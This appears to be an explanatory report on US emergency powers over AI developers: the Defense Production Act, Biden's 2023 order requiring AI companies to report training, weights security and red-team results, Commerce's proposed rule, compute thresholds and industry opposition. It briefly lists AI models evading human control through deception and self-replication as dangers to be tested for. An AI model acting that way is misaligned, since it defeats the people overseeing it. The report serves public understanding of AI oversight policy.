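# Industry opposition to US emergency powers over AI development, and how long executive AI rules last

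## What emergency powers can the US government use over AI developers?

The Defense Production Act (DPA), which Congress passed in 1950 for the Korean War, lets the US president direct private industry for national defense. In October 2023, President Joe Biden invoked it in an executive order that required developers of the largest artificial intelligence (AI) models to tell the government how they trained them and what their safety tests found. Trade groups and their allies criticized the order as an unlawful use of a wartime law. No court ruled on whether the order was lawful, and President Donald Trump revoked it in January 2025, on his first day back in office. In February 2026, Trump's defense secretary, Pete Hegseth, threatened to use a much stronger part of the same law against Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, because it would not let the Pentagon use them for autonomous weapons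 or mass surveillance.

### Orders, rules and statutes

An executive order is a written instruction from the president that federal agencies must follow. It binds a private company only if the Constitution or an act of Congress gives the president power over that company. The Supreme Court applied this principle in 1952, in *Youngstown Sheet & Tube Co. v. Sawyer*. President Harry Truman had ordered his commerce secretary to seize most of the country's steel mills to prevent a strike during the Korean War. The Court held that neither the Constitution nor any act of Congress authorized the seizure. The Defense Production Act then allowed the government to take property, but the government admitted that it had not met the act's conditions.

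The government usually applies a statute to companies through executive orders and regulations. The Defense Production Act gives its powers to the president, and Executive Order 13603, issued in 2012, delegates most of them to the heads of departments. Commerce Department regulations issued under that authority cover how a company must handle a priority order from the government and when it may reject one. A president can amend the executive order quickly. In September 2026 Trump changed it so that the Interior and Energy departments could each use certain energy powers independently, according to the news report *Trump shifts Defense Production Act energy authority to Interior and Energy departments* (2026).

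Regulations take longer. Under the Administrative Procedure Act of 1946, an agency normally publishes a proposed rule in the Federal Register, the government's daily journal, and invites written public comments, commonly for 30 to 60 days. The agency must then consider the comments, answer the significant ones and explain its choices when it publishes the final rule, which ordinarily takes effect at least 30 days later. The act makes exceptions for urgent cases and for military and foreign affairs.

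A proposed rule is not binding, and the agency can choose never to finalize it. A final rule has the force of law, but courts can strike it down if the agency exceeded its statutory authority or reasoned badly. A later administration must usually go through notice and comment again to repeal it. A new president can revoke an executive order with a signature, while a statute remains in force until Congress changes it or it expires.

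### What the DPA allows

The original act had seven titles. Congress let four of them expire in 1953, according to the budget watchdog Taxpayers for Common Sense. Those four covered the powers to requisition property, set wages and prices, settle labor disputes, and control consumer and real estate loans. Titles I, III and VII remain.

**Title I** is the part of the Defense Production Act that lets the president compel companies to act. In *What the Defense Production Act Can and Can't Do to Anthropic*, the law professor Alan Rozenshtein (2026) separates its powers by how far they go. The mildest lets the president require a company to perform a defense contract ahead of its other work. Agencies routinely do this for software and IT services as well as hardware, by attaching a priority rating to the contract (hence "rated orders"). An AI company would have to serve the government's requests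 to a model before anyone else's, but it wouldn't have to change the product.

The other two powers are stronger. Under compelled contracting, the president can require any company he finds capable of the work to accept a contract. Under allocation, he can distribute "materials, services, and facilities" on whatever conditions he considers necessary. The government used allocation in the Korean War to ration aluminum and copper between military and civilian producers, and Rozenshtein says it also relied on these broader powers to redirect vaccines, test kits and medical supplies during the Covid-19 pandemic. Still, he calls them largely untested, and cites James Baker, a former chief judge of the US Court of Appeals for the Armed Forces, who found that the government has barely used allocation since Korea. The powers are worded very broadly, and judges have had few chances to limit them.

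Commerce Department regulations let a company reject a rated order for an item it does not supply, unless the department directs otherwise. Willfully disobeying a valid order is a crime punishable by a fine of up to $10,000, up to a year in prison, or both. The threat to Anthropic raised the unsettled legal question of whether the government can use Title I to make an AI company drop its usage terms or retrain a model.

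**Title III** lets the president use loans, loan guarantees, purchases, purchase commitments and subsidies to expand the supply of goods needed for national defense. Companies can decline these offers. A formal determination that some capacity is essential to national defense generally comes first, and Congress's oversight committees receive notice of the larger commitments.

Recent use of the Defense Production Act (DPA) has leaned heavily toward energy. Trump signed a determination covering natural gas in April 2026, and in October the Energy Department relied on it to put $42 million toward a long-stalled gas pipeline from Pennsylvania to New York, according to Roll Call's *Defense Production Act funds steered to GOP-backed energy projects* (2026). The same month, the administration announced up to $150 million for petroleum production, storage and logistics at refineries in the Department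 of Energy's *Energy Department to Use Defense Production Act Funding to Restart American Refinery* (2026). Much larger sums may follow, since the Pentagon's budget request for fiscal year 2027 included about $30.4 billion for DPA activities, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The DPA Modernization Act of 2026* (2026).

**Title VII** contains the act's definitions and several separate powers. The important one for AI is section 705, which lets the president obtain information from companies by regulation, subpoena or other means, including for studies of whether American industry can support national defense. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department agency that also runs export controls, ordinarily uses this section for its industry surveys. In November 2026, BIS and the Pentagon announced a survey of about 500 manufacturers on what holds back additive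 manufacturing (industrial 3D printing) in the defense supply chain. This survey probably relies on section 705 too. The summary of the Pentagon's announcement does not name a legal basis, but Newsroom America, which carried the announcement, files it under the DPA.

Biden's 2023 order relied on this information power, and the dispute over the order's legality is largely about whether a power to study industry also covers reports about AI models. Title VII also allows voluntary agreements, in which competing companies can coordinate for national defense with some protection from antitrust law, and it contains the legal basis for the committee that reviews foreign investment in American firms.

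### Does the president have to declare an emergency first?

Opponents of the 2023 order often described the DPA as an emergency law, a label that fits the act's history better than its text. Neither Title I nor Section 705 requires an emergency. Title I lets the president give priority to contracts he "deems necessary or appropriate to promote the national defense." The act defines national defense broadly enough to include energy production, homeland security, space and the protection of critical infrastructure. In Title III, a declared emergency mainly loosens the procedure, for instance by letting the president make certain loans without first notifying Congress.

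Title I's one substantive limit applies to controlling the general distribution of a material in the civilian market. To do this, the president must find that the material is scarce, critical and essential to national defense, and that the government cannot otherwise meet its needs without serious dislocation and hardship in that market. The statute requires these findings only for civilian distribution controls, not for ordinary rated orders, although the Congressional Research Service presents them as a condition on all of Title I.

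A bill now before Congress would add an emergency requirement that current law lacks. The DPA Modernization Act of 2026 (H.R. 7688) would allow the president to use the priority and allocation powers only in response to a national emergency that he has declared, a declared natural disaster or a public health emergency. It would also limit controls on civilian distribution to one year, with a possible extension of up to 180 days, according to the text published by the U.S. Congress. The House Financial Services Committee approved the bill 41–0 in April 2026, but the vote is weak evidence of support for the emergency requirement in particular, because the bill is long and also renews the act.

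Grabow (2026) makes a better version of the critics' complaint in *The Defense Production Act*, an essay for the libertarian Cato Institute, objecting that a law made for wartime mobilization has become a "general-purpose tool of presidential economic intervention" under presidents of both parties. The refinery and pipeline money fits that description. But the objection is to how much power Congress delegated, and it does not by itself make any particular use of the act unlawful.

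### The statutes that do depend on an emergency

Two laws from the 1970s are easy to confuse with the DPA. The National Emergencies Act of 1976 sets the procedure for declaring a national emergency, but the emergency powers themselves come from other statutes. The president must proclaim the emergency, publish the proclamation and identify which statutory powers he intends to use. The emergency ends after a year unless he renews it. Congress can end it sooner by joint resolution, but the president can veto the resolution, so in practice Congress needs two-thirds of both houses to end an emergency the president wants to continue.

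The most used emergency law is the International Emergency Economic Powers Act (IEEPA) of 1977, the basis of most American financial sanctions. The president must first declare an emergency over an "unusual and extraordinary threat" that comes wholly or substantially from outside the country. He can then investigate, block or forbid transactions involving property in which a foreign country or foreign national has an interest.

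The government could use the International Emergency Economic Powers Act (IEEPA) to stop an American company from selling access to its models to a designated foreign buyer, or to require a cloud provider to keep records on foreign customers, which Biden's 2023 order also proposed. The law is poorly suited to a model that an American company trains at home for American customers, because there may be no foreign interest to regulate. The Defense Production Act (DPA) is aimed at domestic industry and requires no foreign threat.

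IEEPA is permanent, and the president can renew each emergency himself, but most of the DPA expires unless Congress extends it.

Declaring an emergency does not settle how much power a statute grants, either. In February 2026 the Supreme Court struck down the core of the emergency tariffs Trump had imposed under IEEPA. Rozenshtein connects that ruling with the major questions doctrine, under which the Court requires clear permission from Congress before the executive claims a power of vast economic or political importance. He expects the doctrine to weigh against the more ambitious readings of the DPA too.

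### When the DPA lapses

Congress has always given the DPA an expiry date, and Taxpayers for Common Sense counts at least 53 renewals since 1950. The act has rarely lapsed, though it did from October 1990 to August 1991 and again in the autumn of 2025. Since then Congress has extended it a few months at a time. Information on the first two extensions below comes from the 2025 and 2026 editions of the Congressional Research Service briefing *Reauthorizing the Defense Production Act*.

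| Law | New expiry date |
|---|---|
| Stopgap funding law, November 2025 | January 30, 2026 |
| Annual defense authorization act, December 2025 | September 30, 2026 |
| Stopgap funding law, September 2026 | December 11, 2026 |

Accounts from early 2026 give September 30 as the DPA's expiry date. The Senate Appropriations Committee's *Division B—Authorizing Extensions* (2026), a draft dated August 2, would change that date to December 11, 2026. The bill text that Congress printed when the House took up the measure still has a division under that heading. According to GovCon Wire's *New CR Blocks New Defense Production Starts*, the Senate passed the bill 90–6, the House cleared it 370–48, and it became law on September 2. The article also confirms that the enacted law extended the Technology Modernization Fund, another item on the draft's list, to December 11, so the DPA's extension very probably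 came through unchanged as well.

On December 8, 2026, House appropriators introduced another stopgap funding bill, to run until March 19, 2027, while Senate leaders wanted a larger package that would include the annual defense bill (Smith, 2026, *House Appropriators Introduce CR Through March 19, 2027*). The Senate Appropriations Committee (2026) released its own stopgap text that day, along with a separate set of authorizing extensions, the type of list that had included the DPA in August. As of that evening, Congress had enacted none of these measures, and the DPA was three days from expiring.

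Two proposals would renew the act for longer. H.R. 7688 would extend it to September 30, 2031, and add new limits on Title I. The *Amendment to the Rules Committee Print 119–33*, which Representative French Hill of Arkansas offered to the defense bill for 2027, would change the year to 2031 without those limits.

A lapse in the DPA would remove the powers that matter most to AI developers. Four sections of the act are permanent, including those on voluntary agreements and foreign investment review, but Section 705 and the priority and allocation powers are not. During a lapse, the government could not use the act to demand new reports from an AI company or force a new contract on it. Existing contracts would be less affected. The law firm Haynes Boone's *Defense Production Act Lapse Effects on Rated Contracts and Orders*, written during the 2025 lapse, advised that agencies could not issue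 new rated contracts or add ratings to unrated ones. They could arguably still place new rated orders under umbrella contracts that already carried a rating, because the act's expiry clause does not stop existing contracts from being carried out.

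## What did the 2023 order require AI companies to disclose?

*Executive Order 14110*, which Biden signed on October 30, 2023, mostly gave assignments to federal agencies, such as writing guidelines and running pilot projects. Section 4.2 also placed reporting duties on private companies, which take up less than three of the order's 36 pages in the Federal Register. It gave the secretary of commerce 90 days to start requiring two kinds of report under the DPA, one about AI models and one about the computers that train them.

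### Who had to report, and on what

The model reports applied to companies that were developing a "potential dual-use foundation model" or had shown an intent to develop one. A company had to describe, on an ongoing basis, its current and planned training and how it protected the training process from sophisticated attackers. It had to state who owned and who held the model's weights, the learned numbers that determine the model's output, and how they were protected physically and digitally. Anyone with a copy of the weights can run the model. The company also had to report the results of red-teaming, in which testers try to make a model do harmful things, and explain what it had done about the problems.

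The National Institute of Standards and Technology, the federal standards laboratory, had 270 days to write guidelines for red-teaming. Until then, companies had to report their test results on four dangers: helping non-state actors obtain biological weapons, finding and exploiting software flaws, using software to influence real or virtual events, and self-replication. This interim clause covered only testing "that the company has conducted," so a company that had run no such tests apparently had no results to report. Section 4.2 did not require companies to get a license or their models to reach a particular score, and it gave Commerce no power to stop a training run or a release.

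Any company, individual or other organization that acquired, built or possessed a large computing cluster (many processors networked to work on one job) had to report the cluster's existence, location and total computing power, even if they trained no models themselves.

Biden's order defined a dual-use foundation model mainly by what it could do. It had to be a general-purpose model with at least tens of billions of parameters (weights). It also had to perform well, or be easily modified to perform well, at tasks that pose a serious risk to security, the economy or public health. The order's examples were making it much easier for non-experts to build chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, automating the discovery of software flaws for cyberattacks, and evading human control through deception. A model could meet the definition even if it had safeguards against misuse.

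Much of the reporting concerned plans, and nobody can apply a definition like that to a model that does not exist yet. The order therefore added compute thresholds, based on the number of arithmetic operations used in training, which a company can calculate in advance. The Commerce Department had to set and regularly update the thresholds, in consultation with the State, Defense and Energy departments and the director of national intelligence. Until it set them, the reporting duty applied to any model trained with more than 10^26 operations (a 1 followed by 26 zeros).

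For models trained mainly on biological sequences, such as DNA or proteins, the threshold was a thousand times lower, at 10^23 operations. This threshold fits the definition poorly because protein models do not use broad training data and often have far fewer than tens of billions of parameters. The threshold for computing clusters was a theoretical maximum of 10^20 operations per second, from machines in a single datacenter connected by links faster than 100 gigabits per second.

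Section 4.2 also covered cloud computing, using IEEPA, the law on foreign threats, instead of the DPA. Biden relied on a national emergency over foreign cyberattacks that President Barack Obama had declared in 2015. He directed Commerce to propose rules requiring American cloud providers to report any foreign customer who used their machines to train a large model that could be used for cyberattacks. Foreign resellers of American cloud services would have to pass on the same information and verify their customers' identities, including their means of payment and internet addresses. The provisional threshold was again 10^26 operations, on a cluster that met the order's size test.

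### What Commerce collected in 2024

The order's 90-day deadline was January 28, 2024. Two days earlier, the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security issued a mandatory survey to companies it had identified as developing, or planning to develop, potential dual-use foundation models. The bureau described the survey that September in *Establishment of Reporting Requirements for the Development of Advanced Artificial Intelligence Models* (2024), a proposed rule that would turn this pilot into regular reporting. A company that had answered the survey in full would later have to report only additions and changes.

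The notice does not name the recipients or give their answers, largely because of section 705 of the DPA, which authorizes the survey. That section bars the government from publishing confidential business information from such surveys unless the president determines that withholding it is contrary to the national defense.

BIS came closest to reporting a finding when it estimated that between zero and 15 companies exceeded the thresholds for models and clusters. It is odd that the range starts at zero, because more than seven months earlier BIS had begun a compulsory survey of the companies most likely to exceed them. Either the answers left BIS unsure or it preferred not to reveal what it knew. BIS also wrote that the 10^26 threshold exceeded "all or virtually all models in use," citing a count by the research group Epoch AI. If so, the survey can have produced few test results from models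 above the threshold, and companies probably reported mostly plans and security arrangements.

### The proposed rule of September 2024

BIS released the proposal on September 9, 2024, according to the law firm Mayer Brown's summary, *US Department of Commerce Issues Proposal to Require Reporting* (2024). BIS accepted comments until October 11, and trade groups were among those who objected. It had not finalized the rule when Trump revoked the order.

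To use the Defense Production Act, the Bureau of Industry and Security had to connect the reports to national defense. It pointed out that military suppliers already used AI to maneuver aircraft, interpret signals and detect cyberattacks. The government therefore needed to know how many American companies could build the strongest models, whether those models were reliable enough for military products and secure against sabotage, and what an enemy could do with them. In its press release, the bureau put more weight on safety, describing the information as vital for ensuring that the technology meets "stringent standards for safety and reliability." That aim is closer to product oversight than to a survey of industrial capacity.

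Each quarter, a company would email BIS if it had carried out a training run of more than 10^26 operations or acquired a cluster above the threshold, or planned to do either within six months. These notices would be due on April 15, July 15, October 15 and January 15. BIS would then send detailed questions, which the company would have 30 days to answer. It would have 14 days to complete any missing answers and seven days, which could be extended, to clarify a response. After reporting once, a company with no further activity above the thresholds would have to confirm this for seven quarters in a row before it could stop reporting.

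The notice sets no penalty of its own, but under Section 705, willfully refusing to provide required information carries a maximum penalty of a $10,000 fine and a year in prison, the same as disobeying a Title I order. The fine is trivial for a company that can afford a training run of this size, so the prison term was probably the real deterrent.

BIS estimated that the paperwork would take all respondents a combined 5,000 hours a year. That would be about 333 hours each for 15 companies, or a little over 80 hours a quarter, and 1,000 hours a year each if there were only five. The notice does not break down the estimate. BIS planned to collect the reports under the paperwork approval it already held for its ordinary industry surveys.

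The proposal did not simply copy the order:

| | Executive order, October 2023 | Proposed rule, September 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Who reports on models | Companies | Companies, other organizations and individuals |
| Model threshold | Any model trained with more than 10^26 operations | Any training run of more than 10^26 operations |
| Biological models | More than 10^23 operations | Left to a separate survey |
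| Cluster speed | 10^20 operations a second | More than 10^20 operations a second, without sparsity |
| Cluster network | Over 100 Gbit/s, in a single datacenter | Over 300 Gbit/s, with no single-datacenter test |
| Subjects of model reports | Training, weights, red-team results | The same, plus other information on safety, reliability and national security risks |

The most consequential change is the extra subject in the last row, which BIS listed among the things Section 4.2 "mandates" even though the order's text does not include it. BIS also reserved the right to ask about matters outside the listed subjects, so a company could not know in advance how much it would have to disclose.

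The revised cluster test requires a faster network, which excludes some clusters, but it drops the single-datacenter requirement, which could bring in machines spread over several buildings. The words "without sparsity" rule out using the higher speeds that chip makers advertise for calculations in which many of the numbers are zero.

The change from "model" to "training run" might have opened a gap. For example, a developer might spend 8 × 10^25 operations on pretraining, in which a model learns from a large body of text, and another 4 × 10^25 on reinforcement learning, which rewards it for good answers. The total of 1.2 × 10^26 would exceed the order's threshold. BIS defined training to include both stages but did not make clear whether a company had to add separate runs together, so the developer could have argued that neither run needed reporting.

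### How the two thresholds fit together

A cluster that performs 10^20 operations a second needs a million seconds, or about 11.6 days, to perform 10^26 operations. No cluster reaches its theoretical maximum for long, because processors spend time waiting for data and for each other. At 40% use, the same job takes 2.5 million seconds, or about 29 days. The owner of a cluster at the threshold could therefore train a model at the threshold in about a month.

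Nvidia's H100, the leading AI chip when Biden signed the order, performs roughly 10^15 operations a second on 16-bit numbers, so the reporting threshold for clusters corresponded to about 100,000 of them. The chip is about twice as fast on less precise 8-bit numbers. Neither the order nor the proposed rule distinguished between the two formats, so 50,000 chips could be enough to reach the threshold.

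A cluster of 10,000 H100s would have been well below the threshold for reporting a cluster. Running at 40% of its peak 16-bit speed, it would have needed about 289 days to perform 10^26 operations. BIS would have learned of such a project only from the company's notice about the training run.

Because companies reported quarterly, BIS could learn of some training runs months in advance and others only after they had ended. A company that intended in April to start training on August 1 would have to notify BIS by April 15, three and a half months ahead. If it instead made the decision on April 20 and trained from May 1 to May 30, its next notice would be due on July 15, about six weeks after training ended, and its answers on security and red-teaming might not arrive until mid-August.

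### Would the threshold have worked in 2026?

When BIS wrote the rule, it expected AI development to push more companies over the thresholds, and it noted that updating them could limit the number. Two years later, the more serious problem was that strong models could stay below the thresholds. In December 2026, Anthropic co-founder and chief science officer Jared Kaplan disclosed that most of the Claude models released that year had used less than 10^26 operations. The figure appeared in his post on how to measure AI progress, *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026), and Radar Digital reported it in *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026).

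Another Anthropic co-founder, Sam McCandlish, clarified that the figure includes reinforcement learning, according to backslashN (2026), in *backslashN's Shortform*, a discussion on the forum LessWrong. That later stage of training therefore does not account for the missing operations. McCandlish also said some models below the line had "pushed the frontier of capabilities."

In the same discussion, however, the commenter Vladimir Nesov pointed out that Anthropic's largest models, Mythos and Fable, could still be above 10^26, and guessed that Opus 5.5 probably was too. The rule might well have covered the most capable Claude models while missing many others.

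The order's computing threshold would have covered some competitors more reliably. Our World in Data, drawing on Epoch AI's database, put OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra at about 9.4 × 10^26 operations in December 2026, the highest estimate for any model and more than nine times the threshold. The seven highest estimates were for models from OpenAI, xAI, Meta or Google. But about half of the notable models in the database had no estimate, including many of the newest leading ones. Two companies with comparably dangerous models could have had different duties because one trained its model more efficiently.

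Under the rule, the government would have received no advance notice of training, no information about who held the weights and no red-team results for a model below the threshold. BIS could have lowered the threshold, and the order required Commerce to keep it current, but developers below it had no duty to supply evidence that it should be lowered. Outside estimates were a weak substitute for that evidence. Nesov had guessed that Anthropic trained its Opus 4 models with about 3 × 10^26 operations, and he lowered his guess after Kaplan's disclosure.

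Training compute used to be a better guide to a model's capabilities. Epoch AI explains in *Three issues undermining compute-based AI policies* that when the EU drafted its AI Act, pretraining accounted for 90–99% of training compute, and more of it reliably produced stronger models. Developers now also rely on distillation, in which one model learns from another's outputs, and on synthetic data and reinforcement learning for reasoning. These methods can use a lot of compute that regulators often fail to count. BIS's definition of training covered reinforcement learning but did not clearly cover the compute another model uses to generate the training data.

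Better methods also reduce the compute needed for a given level of ability. Nesov guesses that Fable 5.0 took 3 × 10^26 operations and that the techniques that became available later in 2026 are three times as efficient. If so, a developer could build an equally capable model with 10^26 operations, and a rule for runs of *more than* 10^26 would not apply to it.

The cluster threshold might have closed part of this gap. Acquiring a large cluster was enough to trigger BIS's questions, and those questions had to cover the company's dual-use foundation models, which the rule defined by capability with no minimum compute. A company with a big enough cluster might therefore have had to answer for its smaller models too. This reading is uncertain because BIS also wrote that it intended the requirements for models that met its technical conditions. A company that has rented its computing power, as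 Anthropic largely has, could also argue that it never came "into possession" of a cluster.

More owners would have crossed the cluster threshold by 2026 in any case. According to Epoch AI's *AI scaling*, the record for computing capacity at a single site began climbing rapidly in August 2024, when xAI launched its Colossus 1 datacenter. The record then doubled every seven months, growing almost ninefold by June 2026. Colossus 1 opened with about 100,000 H100s, which put the world's largest site roughly at the threshold, and the largest sites soon far exceeded it.

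The drawback of lowering the model threshold is that it would cover many more models. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (Kumar and Manning, 2025) forecasts that between 103 and 306 models will exceed the EU's threshold of 10^25 operations by the end of 2028. Epoch AI similarly concluded from separate projections that regulators with a fixed threshold must either cope with a large number of models or raise the threshold over time. But raising it would exclude more of the efficient models.

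*Training Compute Thresholds* (2024) defends compute thresholds as a first filter that picks out models for closer examination, a role that doesn't require them to be precise. It recommends that regulators update them and combine them with other measures. As a first filter, the 2023 threshold was a reasonable starting point, since a company could calculate before training whether a model would exceed it, and it affected very few firms. Kaplan's figures are strong evidence against relying on the threshold alone.

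Other measures also have gaps. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, proposed in November 2026 that companies pace themselves partly by pretraining loss, which measures how well a model predicts text. Kaplan welcomed the data but noted that reinforcement learning does not affect this measure, so a limit based on it would not reflect improvements from that stage.

California's SB 53, the state's 2025 law on frontier models, uses the same 10^26 line, so the problem did not end with Biden's order. In November 2026 the state published recommendations that include baseline standards for all AI companies, according to Governor of California's *Governor Newsom's nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026). SB 27, a bill that State Senator Josh Becker introduced on December 8, instead combines a compute line with a spending test. It would apply to developers that have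 trained a model with more than 10^25 operations and spent over $1 billion on frontier AI research in the past year, according to *Analyzing SB 27* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026). The lower compute line would cover more of the efficient models, and the spending test would exclude small firms, including any that built a dangerous model cheaply.

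## Which companies and trade groups objected, and how?

Trade associations, free-market think tanks and Republican officials led the campaign against the 2023 reporting requirements. The few companies that had to file reports mostly did not object publicly. The arguments also changed with the audience. In early 2024, critics told reporters and Congress that Biden had no legal power to demand the reports. When the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) invited comments on its proposed rule that autumn, three large business associations asked mainly for fewer reports and better data security, and did not dispute Biden's legal power.

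### The campaign from October 2023 to March 2024

NetChoice, a trade association whose members include Amazon, Google and Meta, criticized the order on the day Biden signed it. It warned that a "knee-jerk reaction" could stall American innovation and help China, and said existing laws already addressed many concerns about AI, as The Washington Times (2023) reported. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, expected the administration to turn voluntary guidelines into a "back-door regulatory regime for AI." Both objected to regulating AI at all, whatever the legal basis. But Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, welcomed the order's emphasis on testing.

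By December, Republicans in Congress were focusing on the Defense Production Act (DPA). Cathy McMorris Rodgers, who chaired the House Energy and Commerce Committee, told a hearing that the order's broad scope "moves us into a permission based approval process," according to Axios' *GOP digs in on Biden's use of defense powers for AI* (2023). Saif Khan, a Commerce Department adviser, replied that the department saw it as "really just an information gathering exercise." Khan's description was closer to the text, since Section 4.2 gave Commerce no power to approve or refuse a model. Senator Mike Rounds of South Dakota said Republicans would rather legislate on the matter, though he didn't question Biden's intentions.

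The campaign grew in January 2024, as the order's first major deadlines approached. *Conservatives prepare attack on Biden's AI order* (Chatterjee and Bordelon, 2024), a Politico article, described efforts by lobbyists, Republican lawmakers and conservative activists to undo the parts of the order that applied to industry. Carl Szabo, NetChoice's general counsel, called the reporting duty "a clear violation of executive authority" and predicted a "swift rebuke from the courts" once somebody challenged it. Other lobbyists hinted they might sue when Commerce began to use its new power. The article came out on January 26, the day BIS issued its mandatory survey.

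In the Senate, aides to Ted Cruz, the senior Republican on the Commerce Committee, said his office was exploring changes to the DPA to weaken Biden's order. John Thune, then the Republican whip, said he was working with Cruz and others to stop the DPA from supporting new AI testing rules. Congress passed no such limit before Trump revoked the order a year later. Even the emergency requirement in H.R. 7688, the 2026 renewal bill, would not apply to the power Biden used to demand information.

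The campaign produced one lawsuit, which sought government records. In November 2023, the Americans for Prosperity Foundation, which has ties to the conservative Koch network, requested documents explaining the administration's use of the DPA. When Commerce and the National Institute of Standards and Technology did not respond, it sued on January 26 under the Freedom of Information Act (FOIA), the law on public access to federal records. Announcing the case, Americans for Prosperity (2024) said that AI "is a reality, not an emergency." Rounds made the same point to Politico, although the DPA's information power does not depend on an emergency.

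The White House would not tell Politico why it had chosen the Defense Production Act. Ben Buchanan, its special adviser on AI, had given a reason at a public event: "there is — no kidding — a national security concern." A Commerce spokesperson repeated that the department was gathering information only about a "limited set of advanced models."

Twenty state attorneys general, led by Sean Reyes of Utah, wrote to Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo on February 2. They warned that Biden's order could centralize federal control over AI, Fox News reported. They argued that Congress wrote the Defense Production Act to increase production, while the order was "about regulating technological development, not about encouraging the production of anything." They also said the order would make companies conduct tests based on federal regulations as well as report the results.

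House Republicans drew on the letter for legal support at a hearing on March 21 (House Oversight Committee, *White House Overreach on AI*, 2024). Nancy Mace of South Carolina, who chaired the subcommittee, pointed to the attorneys general when she called this use of the DPA "executive overreach and, quite frankly, illegal." Three of the four witnesses agreed that Biden had gone too far: Thierer, Jennifer Huddleston of the Cato Institute, and Neil Chilson of the Abundance Institute, a nonprofit that promotes emerging technologies.

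Chilson (2024) made the most detailed legal case in his written testimony, *Government Overreach in the Presidential Executive Order on Artificial Intelligence*. He argued that the DPA exists to ensure the country can produce what its defense needs, that America already led the world in AI, and that the reports would not increase production and might discourage it. He also objected that Biden had acted while Congress was considering dozens of AI bills.

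Some claims at the hearing overstated what the order required. Mace said companies would have to share their most valuable secrets with Commerce "on a daily basis." The order required reporting on an "ongoing" basis, and BIS later proposed quarterly notices. Huddleston said developers would have to submit to "government-run red teaming," but Section 4.2 required them to report test results and did not put the government in charge of the tests.

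Democrats mostly defended the order on practical grounds. Gerry Connolly of Virginia, the subcommittee's senior Democrat, noted that none of the 28 AI bills Chilson had mentioned had become law, and said a president had to act when Congress would not. Nicol Turner Lee of the Brookings Institution, the Democrats' witness, agreed that Biden had turned to the DPA because Congress had not legislated. But a practical reason for using a power doesn't establish the legal authority to use it. Truman had a practical reason for seizing the steel mills, and he lost in court. Some Democrats were uneasy about the method. A Democratic aide on the Senate Commerce Committee told Politico that the DPA was nice to have but that nobody should use it "in a heavy-handed fashion."

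The Republicans' July 2024 platform then pledged to repeal the order, saying that it hindered innovation and imposed left-wing ideas on AI. Trump had also promised to scrap Biden's AI policies, according to Bloomberg Government's *GOP Sees Opportunity for Trump in Biden’s AI and Energy Order* (2025), published a few days before he took office.

### What the commenters asked BIS to change

The U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2024), the country's largest business lobby, filed its comment on the proposed rule on October 11, the last day BIS accepted comments. Two technology associations filed the same day. The Computer & Communications Industry Association, which represents computer, internet and telecommunications companies, set out its requests in *Comments of the Computer & Communications Industry Association* (2024). The Software & Information Industry Association, which has nearly 400 member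 companies, responded in *Establishing Reporting Requirements for the Development of Advanced AI Models & Computing Clusters* (2024).

None of the three said that the rule lacked authority under the DPA. SIIA came close to endorsing the arrangement, calling BIS's experience with export controls an important factor in the agency's role under the order and the DPA.

Other commenters, including Mozilla (2024), were more concerned with open-source AI, which outsiders can download and modify. Mozilla makes the Firefox browser and offers software for running language models on a user's own computer. In its *Comments to the Bureau of Industry and Security's Proposed Rule* (2024), the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a Washington think tank, criticized the compute threshold.

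| Commenter | Accepted | Opposed | Asked for |
|---|---|---|---|
| U.S. Chamber of Commerce | Reporting once a year | Quarterly reports, vague instructions | Confidential, secure handling and an exemption from FOIA |
| CCIA | The aim of safe and reliable models | Quarterly reports, 30-day deadline for answers | Reports once or twice a year, 60 days for answers, open consultation on the questions |
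| SIIA | BIS's role and the order's overall aims | Quarterly reports, broad questions, delivery by email | Reports once or twice a year, secure storage, alignment with foreign rules |
| Mozilla | Collecting data on frontier models | Unclear duties for open-source contributors | Threshold reviews at least every six months, a definition of "planned" |
| ITIF | Assessing models for security risks | Relying on compute alone | Assessment by capability, requirements adapted to open models |

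SIIA's comment also suggests what BIS had asked in its January survey. SIIA wanted BIS to update the benchmarks it collected, put less emphasis on whether a company would "pause" development, and be realistic about the role of outside evaluators, who usually can't decide whether a model is fit for release. The proposed rule lists subjects for the reports but leaves the detailed questions for later, so SIIA probably learned of those questions from members that had received the survey. SIIA also asked BIS to let companies explain that some safeguards belong in the product built on a model. A chatbot can filter dangerous requests even if the underlying model would answer them.

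Mozilla suggested that BIS ask additional questions about training data and about red-team results on bias and other harms, and hoped that BIS could make the answers available. It also asked BIS to share what it learned about cyber threats with other AI companies and open-source developers. The business associations wanted companies' answers kept confidential, and Section 705's confidentiality rule would have favored them.

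ITIF wanted BIS to follow draft federal guidelines that assess risk by what a model can do. The efficient Claude models of 2026 supported its objection by showing how much a compute threshold can miss. But a capability test is hard to apply before a model exists. Mozilla's request for a threshold review every six months would have been easier to adopt, although Mozilla wanted the reviews to keep the rule from covering smaller developers, not to extend it to efficient models.

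Large developers were less visible in this debate than their trade associations. Microsoft, a major cloud provider and AI developer, commented in its own name that spring, but in a separate consultation on models whose weights anyone can download. It said developers should be free to choose their licensing terms and distribution methods, and warned against rules that put an "undue burden" on those decisions, according to Export Compliance Daily's *Commerce Hears Arguments Favoring and Against Export Controls on AI Models* (2024). SIIA opposed export controls on such models in the same consultation. Neither position implies opposition to confidential reports.

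Some commenters supported the rule or wanted it to go further. In its *Comment on BIS Reporting Requirements for the Development of Advanced AI Models* (2024), the Center for AI Policy, an advocacy group, backed quarterly reports but urged Congress to authorize them explicitly, which would have removed the legal doubt. Chaudhry's *Request for Comment on BIS Rule* (2024), written for the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on the risks of advanced AI, asked for broader reporting, a confidential channel for employees at AI companies, and a registry of chips to track large clusters.

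### How strong were the practical objections?

The worry about leaks was the best founded. BIS would have held the locations of the country's largest AI clusters and details of how companies protected their models. At the March hearing, Mace cited a warning by John Villasenor of Brookings that this could become a "target list" for a foreign adversary. She also noted that hackers had broken into Raimondo's email account the year before. Asked whether Commerce could keep the data from China, Thierer and Chilson said no and Turner Lee said yes.

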